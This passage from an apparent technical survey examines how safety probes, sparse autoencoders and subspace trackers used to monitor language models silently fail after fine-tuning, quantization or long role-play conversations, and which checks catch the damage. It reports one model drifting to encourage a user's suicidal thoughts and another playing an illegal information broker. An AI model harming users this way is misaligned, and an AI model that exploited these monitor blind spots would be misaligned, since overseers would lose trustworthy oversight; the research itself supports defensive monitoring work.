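| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
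| OLMo-2-7B, base to first post-training stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise in the share of benign prompts flagged, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 rather than about 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the separate draws.) A service with a million benign prompts a day would go from flagging about 10,000 of them to about 151,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no headline cell had a larger AUROC change. None of the 18 probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

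In the one cell that failed open, the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 64%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0043. An operator who checked only AUROC after each update couldn't have distinguished this case from the first row, even though the two need opposite corrections.

Four of the ten cells that failed closed were borderline, because their ranges across draws included ratios below 2. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, only five cells failed closed, but the same cell still failed open.

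The difference between the phases doesn't show that instruction tuning is the main cause. In the first phase, both models received raw text. In the second, the instruction-tuned models received prompts in their chat format, and the probes averaged over only the user's message. When Shire and Kim used the last position of the formatted prompt, no second-phase probe failed closed and three failed open. They also reselected the layer for that test, so the position may not be the only reason for the different result.

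The increase in false positives also depends on the kind of benign prompt. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate on the main dataset by only 17%. But the same probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound harmful, 2.2 times as often after the update. A threshold can therefore remain accurate for typical requests but fail for the ones users would be most annoyed to have blocked.

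### A shift that no principal angle can detect

Suppose benign scores are normal and their spread stays constant. A false-positive rate of 1.01% puts the threshold 2.32 standard deviations above the mean score, and a rate of 15.12% puts it 1.03 above. The mean must therefore have risen by

2.32 − 1.03 = 1.29

standard deviations.

The same shift roughly predicts the change in detection. Under the formula in the previous section, an AUROC of 0.917 means the average harmful score is 1.96 standard deviations above the average benign one. If both classes move up by 1.29 standard deviations, the share of harmful prompts above the threshold should rise from 36% to 82%. The measured share rose from 39.6% to 79.1%.

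An update could produce this shift by adding the same vector v to every activation. Centring removes the shift, as in the earlier example with three axes, so the active subspace would not change and every principal angle would be zero, but every probe score would change by w·v. If w·v equals 1.29 standard deviations of the benign scores, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15%, and no alarm based on the settled subspace can detect the shift.

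Tracking the mean as well would reveal the shift, but not whether it affects the probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on several datasets and measured how far the average benign activation moved, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The mean moved by 28.9 units after 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and by 22.3 after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Although the mean moved less in the safety run, the false-positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of 4.6 across the layers tested, compared with 1.6 after the Alpaca run.

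The direction of the shift helps explain the difference. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe's weight vector, but their components along it were about −0.04 units for Alpaca and 0.78 for the safety data. An alarm based on the mean would have to measure this small component separately for each probe, which amounts to monitoring the probe's scores.

A streaming tracker might also react briefly to a pure shift, because the running mean it subtracts takes time to catch up. Until then, all new activations share an offset. For the Alpaca run, the squared length of that offset would be about 830, roughly a fifth of the total variance of 4,096 in these units. This could be enough to rotate the estimated subspace. An alarm would be of little use, since the Alpaca run did little damage.

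### Changes in spread

A shift alone does not explain most of the large changes that Shire and Kim observed. Their two-moment model uses the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). It predicts each new score as

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many predicted scores exceed the old threshold.

Changes in spread have a large effect on the false-positive rate because a 1% threshold is far out in the tail. If normal scores become 30% more spread out around the same mean, the rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. If the mean instead rises by half a standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the rate rises to 3.4%. Both changes together raise it to 8.0%.

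Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its evaluation scores. The two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% for the shift-only model. Many of the rates barely changed, which made them easy to predict. In the 22 combinations where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was accurate in 17 and the shift-only model in nine. The corresponding figures in the first phase were 103 and 32 out of 120.

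The model explains the change after the fact, since it uses scores from the updated language model. It also doesn't identify what happened to the activations. The scores could spread out because a rotation mixed a high-variance direction into the one the probe reads, which a tracker might detect. But they could spread out by the same amount without any rotation if every activation moved 30% further from the mean, which would increase every eigenvalue by 69%.

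### Checks that find the damage

The two-moment model leads to a simple test after an update. The operator keeps the benign prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the new scores. With Φ as before, the estimated false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁).

The check, which needs no new labels, flags the update if this estimate is at least double or at most half the old model's.

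Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. A combination counts as damaged if the actual false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The direct count in the table is the share of stored prompts that score above the threshold, without the normal approximation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for any difference between two distributions, compares the probe's scores on the stored prompts before and after the update.

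| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule raised no false alarms, but it missed almost all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found the most damage, but it also flagged almost half of the harmless changes.

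One reason is that the test is sensitive to any difference in the scores, and large samples make tiny differences detectable. With 1,000 normally distributed scores each before and after, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is significant at the usual 5% level. That shift raises the false-positive rate from 1% to only 1.5%, and doubling the rate would take a shift of 0.27. With 10,000 scores each, the test would flag a shift that raises the rate to only 1.1%.

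About two thirds of the combinations in this comparison were damaged. If only one update in ten did damage, and each check were as accurate as it was here, about 19% of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms would be correct, compared with 50% for the estimated-rate check.

This is a bad sign for general drift alarms, including those based on rotation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the advantage of using only the scores of the probe it was meant to protect. A subspace tracker responds to changes in k directions, most of which may have little effect on that probe, so it has more ways to raise a false alarm. It can also miss a shift in the mean, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects easily. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms, but would help only if harmful updates tended to rotate the subspace more than harmless ones.

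The same problem occurs outside language models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a drift statistic for models that predict from tables of data. On average, the statistic correctly raised no alarm for only 50% of harmless shifts. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence increased this to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. The paper also proves that the loss of accuracy depends on how much data moves into the region where the model makes mistakes, which no statistic can measure without labels.

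The estimated-rate check avoids this limit because the false-positive rate depends only on benign prompts, and the operator already knows that the stored prompts are benign. Because the stored prompts include no harmful ones, the check can't directly measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. Measuring that requires a stored set of labelled harmful prompts.

An alternative is to monitor a tool's errors instead of its inputs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore shifts that don't substantially reduce performance. Its sequential tests check for a significant rise in a chosen error measure, using true labels that may arrive late or for only some cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also bases its alarm on estimates of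 the model's average risk over time.

### Re-setting the threshold

To repair the threshold, the operator scores the same stored prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The rate after a single reset is less exact, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the 1% target when the operator uses 1,000 prompts.

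A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral cell with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, with the old threshold, it caught 79.1% but also flagged 15% of benign prompts. Resetting the threshold lowered detection to 35.1%. In most other first-phase cells, detection after the reset was close to the original rate or above it.

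Resetting the threshold works well only when the probe still separates the classes. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared two failures using artificial scores. Moving all scores by the same amount reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. For a large shift of this kind, a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones to tell these failures apart.

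Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored benign prompts. An operator could choose a new threshold that flags the same share of all traffic as before, but this assumes that the share of harmful prompts hasn't changed. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5% at the time of the update, the new threshold was too high and the probe caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Realignment, which restored AUROC in Duan's benchmark, also did not reliably bring the false-positive rate back to its target in Shire and Kim's tests. With a general linear map, the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map limited to rotations and reflections plus an offset, it was still off by that much in 13. An operator who realigns activations therefore still has to check the threshold.

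All of this assumes that the update and the stored prompts are trustworthy, because someone who controls either can defeat some of these checks.

### Whether a tracker would have raised an alarm

Without measured principal angles, we can only infer whether the subspace rotated in these updates. Shire and Kim found a CKA of 0.993 or higher at every layer for the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, although false positives roughly tripled. As with the LoRA adapters in the previous section, a high CKA doesn't show whether the subspace rotated.

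This study and Tsatsos's both include the update from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version. Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 24°, while the AUROC of the transferred probe rose by 0.017. In Shire and Kim's test, AUROC also rose slightly, but the false-positive rate rose to 2.2 times its previous value. The 15° alarm imagined in the previous section would therefore be a false alarm here for an operator who only needs the ranking, but useful to one who relies on the threshold.

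The same question arises for Tsatsos's distilled models, where the ranking also survived the rotation. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A stable AUROC therefore isn't enough to call a rotation alarm false, although these figures don't show how a calibrated probe would behave, because nobody had tuned the threshold to a target rate.

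An operator can check a threshold after a known update by rescoring the stored prompts, without measuring subspace rotation. Rescoring them on a schedule can also catch unannounced updates. The prompts stay the same, so any substantial change in their scores must come from the model or the way it runs. This test can't detect a change in what users send, so a rotation tracker could still add information there.

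## Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

An operator can test a frozen probe on labelled prompts but can't test an SAE this way, because nobody knows which of its many features correctly describe a given activation. Researchers instead judge a frozen SAE partly by whether the same features stay active after an update and partly by how accurately it still reconstructs the activations. An SAE can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

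### Four fine-tuned copies of one model

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and analyzed them with SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. The original was already instruction-tuned, so the study tests further fine-tuning rather than the step from a base model to an assistant.

The tasks were inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Training changed all the weights. Each task had 2,000 training examples, except tool calling, which had 50.

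Chopra ran the same held-out text from each task through the model before and after training. For every token, Chopra computed the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, and between the old and new lists of feature strengths. The table gives the averages at the end of training for the widest SAEs, which have 262,144 features.

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
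|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the inference task, without specifying an SAE width. On that task, feature similarity at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 training examples and was still falling when training ended, so longer training would probably have lowered it further.

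A similarity of 0.960 is close to 1 but corresponds to an angle of 16°. It may also understate the change, because Chopra did not subtract the mean activation. Suppose each activation has a part of length 3 that all tokens share and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that is specific to the token. If the shared part stays fixed and the specific part turns by 53°, the cosine similarity is (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.960. A tracker that subtracts the mean would measure only the part that turned.

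### How thresholds amplify small movements

Chopra's SAEs use a rule called JumpReLU. The encoder gives each feature a score, and the feature's strength equals that score if it is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise. If a feature's score is just below the threshold, a slight increase can therefore raise its strength from zero to about the threshold value.

Take two features that point along two axes at right angles, with scores equal to the activation's coordinates and thresholds of 1. Fine-tuning moves an activation slightly:

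| | Before | After | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.980 |
| Feature strengths | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1.1) | 0 |

Each score changed by 0.2, but each feature's strength changed by 1.1. Adding a third feature with a score that stays at 3 would raise the similarity to 0.996 for the scores and 0.881 for the strengths, close to Chopra's figures for the inference task at layer 7.

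The SAE's squared reconstruction error in this example is 0.81 both before and after fine-tuning, so a reconstruction test would not detect the change. A rotation alarm might not fire either, because both activations lie in the plane of the two features. If that plane is the active subspace, movement within it leaves every principal angle at zero.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this amplification in public SAEs for the small Pythia models by setting one feature to zero and recording how the features at the next layer changed. Most of these SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps only the k highest scores, so the lowest score kept acts as a threshold. For the typical feature that switched on or off, the activation changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as the score. When the set of active features changed, the features that switched accounted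 for 73% to 84% of the total squared change, compared with only 5% in an SAE with a plain ReLU, where activation rises smoothly from zero.

Features also switch off when the model stays the same and only the wording of the text changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features of a GPT-2 SAE remained active. The features closest to the activation cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. Paraphrasing would be a useful baseline for Chopra's results, because if rewording a prompt changes the features as much as fine-tuning does, fine-tuning hasn't made the SAE much less reliable than it already was.

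Small changes to the weights can have a similar effect. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and correlated each feature's strength before rounding with its strength afterward on the same tokens. With 7-bit weights, the model predicted text slightly better, but 18.7% of features had a correlation of 0.9 or less. With 6-bit weights, 48.7% did. Weak features changed most. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak strength stayed above 0.9, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

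Quantization hardly affected the ranking of frozen probes, so an update that is safe for probes may still change much of an SAE's output. But the comparison is rough, because the SAE test used plain rounding and several formats in the probe benchmark use more careful methods.

### Which directions carried the drift

To find the main directions of change, Chopra subtracted each token's old activation from its new one, centred the differences and computed their principal components. The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance of the differences at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. The drift at layer 22 was therefore more spread out, as well as larger.

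The concentration at layer 7 may come from a few tokens. Chopra does not describe normalising the tokens' activations, so a slight change in a few massive ones could produce one dominant direction. The cosine similarities don't have this problem because they give each token equal weight.

These are also directions of change, not directions of the active subspace, so they don't show whether the subspace rotated.

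Chopra then pushed 500 of the original activations by one standard deviation along each drift direction and recorded which features flipped on or off. Between one and five directions per model and layer caused unusually many flips. For each of these directions, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often and had a language model sort their published descriptions into categories. After inference training, four of the ten features listed at layer 22 concerned computer code, which the task doesn't involve.

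Chopra concludes from these lists that refusal training is unusual in disrupting early layers more than late ones, since it has 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But each unusual direction contributes exactly ten features, so the totals reflect only the number of such directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the first table contradict the conclusion, because features changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7 after refusal training. The flips are also simulated, so the lists don't count features that actually switched between the old and new models.

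### Whether the SAE remained usable

Chopra's study covers one model with a billion parameters and uses 100 test examples per task, except for tool calling, which has 13. The test text came from the same task as the training data, where fine-tuning would be expected to change the model most. Most importantly, feature similarity is only a proxy for whether the SAE remains usable. Chopra reports neither reconstruction error nor any test of whether the features kept their meanings.

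In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. They measured unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Switching from web text to chat text while keeping the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Both effects were modest, and the change of text had a larger effect than the change of weights.

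The active features changed much more. Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both versions of each model and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between versions. Of the features active in either version on these tokens, 10% to 50% were active in both. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. The overlap was probably higher on the other tokens, whose activations had changed less.

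They interpret this as fine-tuning reusing old features in new situations, and they tested the idea on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base and chat models, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

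So the old dictionary still contained features that controlled refusal, but someone choosing them before fine-tuning would have picked mostly the wrong ones. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the base model received plain text and the chat model received its usual template. The experiment tested whether features controlled refusal, so it doesn't show whether people's descriptions of the features were still accurate.

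An SAE can still reconstruct activations well after drastic changes to the model's weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a 2026 study of pruned models, applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the model's weights. Unexplained variance rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with a careful pruning method and to 0.077 with a cruder one.

Such low values should be treated with some caution, though. The SAE left only 0.011 of the variance unexplained with about 11 active features per token, while one for Gemma 2 2B left 0.267 unexplained with 89. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible reason. When a few huge activations make up most of the variance, an SAE can score well by reconstructing them even if it describes ordinary tokens poorly.

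Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error on average than SAEs for base models, but were far less useful for identifying machine-generated text.

### Direct measurements of the subspace

None of these SAE studies measured principal angles. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-Act*, came closer while developing a memory-saving training method that relies on a fixed activation subspace. To check that the subspace stays put, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B for three epochs on RTE, an inference dataset, and compared the leading directions before and after. Their measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which in terms of the projection distance is

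overlap = 1 − D²/k.

The overlap was close to 1 at all three layers examined for k = 1, so the dominant direction had hardly moved. The overlap was slightly lower but still high for k = 32.

The average overlap can stay high even when one direction turns a lot. If 31 of 32 directions stay fixed and the last turns by 90°, the overlap is still 31/32, or 0.97. The result for k = 1 is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because Dong and colleagues do not describe centring the activations, so the dominant direction may mostly follow the mean activation.

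*One Model to Translate Them All?* reports the opposite pattern. Gain, Singh and Ekbal fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to translate English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, each on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They averaged each model's activations over the words of a translation, centred them and computed principal angles between the models. The median angle was large in the upper layers.

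The choice of rank could explain part of the contrast. A single dominant direction usually has a large eigengap, while a larger subspace may have a small one and rotate with sampling noise. Gain and colleagues do not state how many directions they kept, and neither study compared two samples from one unchanged model to measure this noise.

The two studies also measured different layers. Dong and colleagues looked at the inputs to the first, middle and last blocks of Llama but not at the last block's output, which may be where most of the change happened in the translation models. Gain and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model with the original using CKA. For the translated text, CKA was 0.85 to 0.88 one layer before the end and 0.15 to 0.29 at the final layer. Because CKA ignores shared rotations, the low scores at the final layer mean that the relations between sentences changed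 too.

The two studies measured principal angles between different pairs of models. Dong and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier version, which is the comparison an operator needs after an update. Gain and colleagues compared sibling models that had each moved away from the same original. If a direction turns by 30° in each sibling, and the two turns are at right angles to each other, the resulting directions are 41° apart. The siblings were also trained far more extensively than Dong and colleagues' model, and if each sibling read text in its own target language, the difference in text would have added to the angles.

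### Would an alarm help?

A rough calculation suggests that the drift in Chopra's models might have triggered an alarm. If activations keep their lengths, a similarity of 0.960 implies an average squared movement of 2 × (1 − 0.960), or 8% of the squared length. The leading drift direction at layer 22 carried a third of the drift's variance, or up to 2.6% of the squared length if tokens have similar lengths. The weakest of 32 tracked directions can hold at most 1/32 of the variance, about 3.1%, and usually holds much less. Drift along a direction outside the subspace could therefore displace the weakest tracked direction and trigger an alarm. Drift inside the subspace, as in the two-feature example, would go undetected.

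The alarm's usefulness depends on how the operator uses the SAE. It would probably be a false alarm for an operator who only needs accurate reconstruction, or who searches for relevant features again after each update. An operator who monitors a fixed list of features would want the warning, because the refusal experiment suggests that such a list can become outdated while the dictionary still works.

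That operator knows when the fine-tuning happened and can test the list directly. For each feature, they can run stored texts that used to activate it through the fine-tuned model and count how often it still activates. A sensible baseline would be how often the feature stays active in the old model when the texts are paraphrased.

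## Factuality directions that reverse within a conversation

Fine-tuning tells an operator when to retest a frozen tool, but a probe can also fail partway through a conversation, while the weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found conversations in which a probe for factual accuracy began to score false answers above true ones. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

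### Fitting the direction

The experiments use yes/no questions. A language model drafted them and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers then removed ambiguous cases. Because "Yes" is correct about as often as "No", a probe can't score well just by telling the two words apart. Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a language model. Topic questions concern the subject of one conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

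For each question, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model both possible answers in turn, as if it had just replied "Yes" or "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers. With φ as the probe's score, their summary measure is

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

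If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −3, a question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores later become −2 and 1, it adds −3. A shift that changes all scores equally, like the ones that broke thresholds after model updates, doesn't affect the margin. A negative margin therefore means that false answers score higher than true ones on average.

A short prompt was enough to reverse the first version of the probe. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked two questions, which the model answered falsely. After these exchanges, the probe's margin on unrelated science questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

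The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the real facts. The expected answer was now false in half the training data, so the probe could not rely on expectation alone. They used this stricter probe for the main experiments.

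### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One test conversation was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written the replies, although it had not, and appended the test questions at different points.

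The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly, which measures its behaviour rather than the probe.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

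The stricter probe's margin similarly stayed positive on generic questions throughout both conversations but became negative on the topic questions. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the machine consciousness result, because the study labels denials of experience as factual and philosophers dispute that.

The results on generic questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer by how well the probe classified held-out generic questions, including after the test conversations. But the reversal on topic questions doesn't depend on this choice, because the conversations had similar effects in most layers from the point where factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model.

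The probe reversed on replayed text that Gemma had not written, and the result was much the same when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker.

The reversal can therefore happen quickly, and it can be partly undone. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered substantially but stayed negative. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

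Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. The margins hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, rather than to any text in its context. This fits the argument experiment, though they tested only two stories.

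The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth direction without labels, also often fell below chance on the topic questions.

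Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the output, was also unreliable. The researchers fitted a separate direction just before the answer. Adding it normally makes "Yes" more likely, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely on chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely.

### Probes that resist reversal

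Other experiments suggest that reversal depends on how the probe was trained and on the kind of role the model plays. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing types of probe on models told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a true answer from the normal assistant and a false one from the character, then placed both after the same character prompt.

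On Gemma 3 27B, one probe's AUROC was 0.982 when each answer followed its original prompt. With the shared prompt it fell to 0.201, so the probe usually ranked false answers above true ones. This was partly because many probes had learned to detect whether an answer obeyed instructions. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer obeyed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception was a probe that was usually reversed.

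Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe that included questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its average AUROC with the shared prompt was at least 0.900 on all three models, though its AUROC for one character, a British wizard, was only 0.693 on Gemma 3. The training data resemble the opposite-day control, which did not prevent reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so nobody knows whether their probe would still work in a long conversation.

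*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found little movement. Prompts or example answers made Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the roles convincingly, but false claims that these figures believed still scored close to other false claims on the same topics. The test statements were in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put them in the model's reply. This placement probably doesn't explain the different results, because moving the statements to the reply made little difference. It may matter more that the model in the chakras conversation had already endorsed the false claims over several turns, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

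### Two classes that exchange places

A reversal can leave the active subspace exactly where it was. Suppose true and false answers are equally common and their average activations are +au and −au, where u is a unit vector and a is a distance. If both classes have the same covariance Σ around their averages, the overall mean is zero and the overall covariance is

C = Σ + a²uuᵀ.

If the two classes exchange places, the covariance becomes Σ + (−a)²uuᵀ, which is the same matrix as before. Its eigenvectors are unchanged, so every principal angle is zero. The direction from false to true answers has turned by 180°, from u to −u, but both vectors span the same subspace.

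However, the probe now misclassifies the answers it used to classify correctly. If a = 1 and each class is normally distributed along u with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracy of a probe along u with a threshold of zero falls from 84% before the exchange to 16% after it, and its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.08.

If each class also has the same symmetric distribution around its average, the exchange leaves the entire distribution of activations unchanged. A better subspace tracker therefore wouldn't detect it, and neither would measuring the mean, the energy outside the subspace or the distribution of the probe's scores. The exchange is purely what the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls real drift, a change in how labels depend on the data, as opposed to virtual drift, a change in the data itself. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation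 in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that no statistic computed from the data alone can detect such drift.

If true and false answers aren't equally common, the reversal shifts the mean. When 80% of answers are true, for example, the mean moves from 0.6a to −0.6a along u. The classes add a variance of 0.64a² along u both before and after the reversal, so the centred subspace still doesn't rotate.

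An operator may not have even this clue in live use, because Lampinen and colleagues scored both answers to every question, while an operator sees only the answer the model gives. Gemma's answers about chakras changed along with the probe's scores. If the model usually gives the answer that the probe currently scores as factual, the operator will see high scores both at the start, when the answers are mostly true, and at the end, when they are false.

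Lampinen and colleagues did not measure whether the active subspace moved in these conversations. It may well have rotated, since a long conversation about chakras introduces new vocabulary, style and role. But a sceptical discussion of chakras could cause a similar rotation without reversing the probe. A useful experiment would compare the principal angles in both kinds of conversation.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, provide the closest measurement. They ran 600 conversations of 15 turns on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 30 written characters, and fitted a 10-dimensional subspace that distinguishes the characters. The share of the activations' energy inside that subspace varied by at most 0.7 percentage points across turns. But in two of the three models, the AUROC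 for identifying characters within it changed by more than 0.03, the limit the researchers had set.

Sun and colleagues chose their subspace for its ability to separate characters, not for its variance, so stable energy doesn't prove that the active subspace stayed still. The top ten principal components were much worse than the fitted subspace at identifying characters. On Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.909 for the fitted subspace and 0.771 for the full activations. A tracker that followed those ten components would miss much of the information about which character the model is playing.

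An operator needs labels to catch a reversal and can get them with Lampinen and colleagues' method. The operator can copy the conversation, append questions with known answers to the copy, and compute the margin without the user seeing it. The questions have to match the current topic, because generic ones would have missed both reversals. Matching them is practical for a service with a narrow subject, such as medical advice, but difficult for a general chatbot.

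### Following one named direction

An operator who already knows what kind of drift to look for can choose a direction in advance instead of estimating a subspace. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with a direction that represents a model's usual character as a helpful assistant.

Researchers told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses in which it fully adopted the role. They also averaged its activations over its normal responses. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the mean of the role averages. A low projection onto the axis means the model's activations are more like those from role-play than those from its normal responses.

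Lu and colleagues followed this projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four topics. The projection fell substantially in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. In one therapy-like conversation, Llama drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

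The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in its change from the previous response. Drift was therefore more a reaction to that message than a steady change, and ordinary requests could undo it. In one case, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information, and a series of requests for explanations brought its projection back to the normal range.

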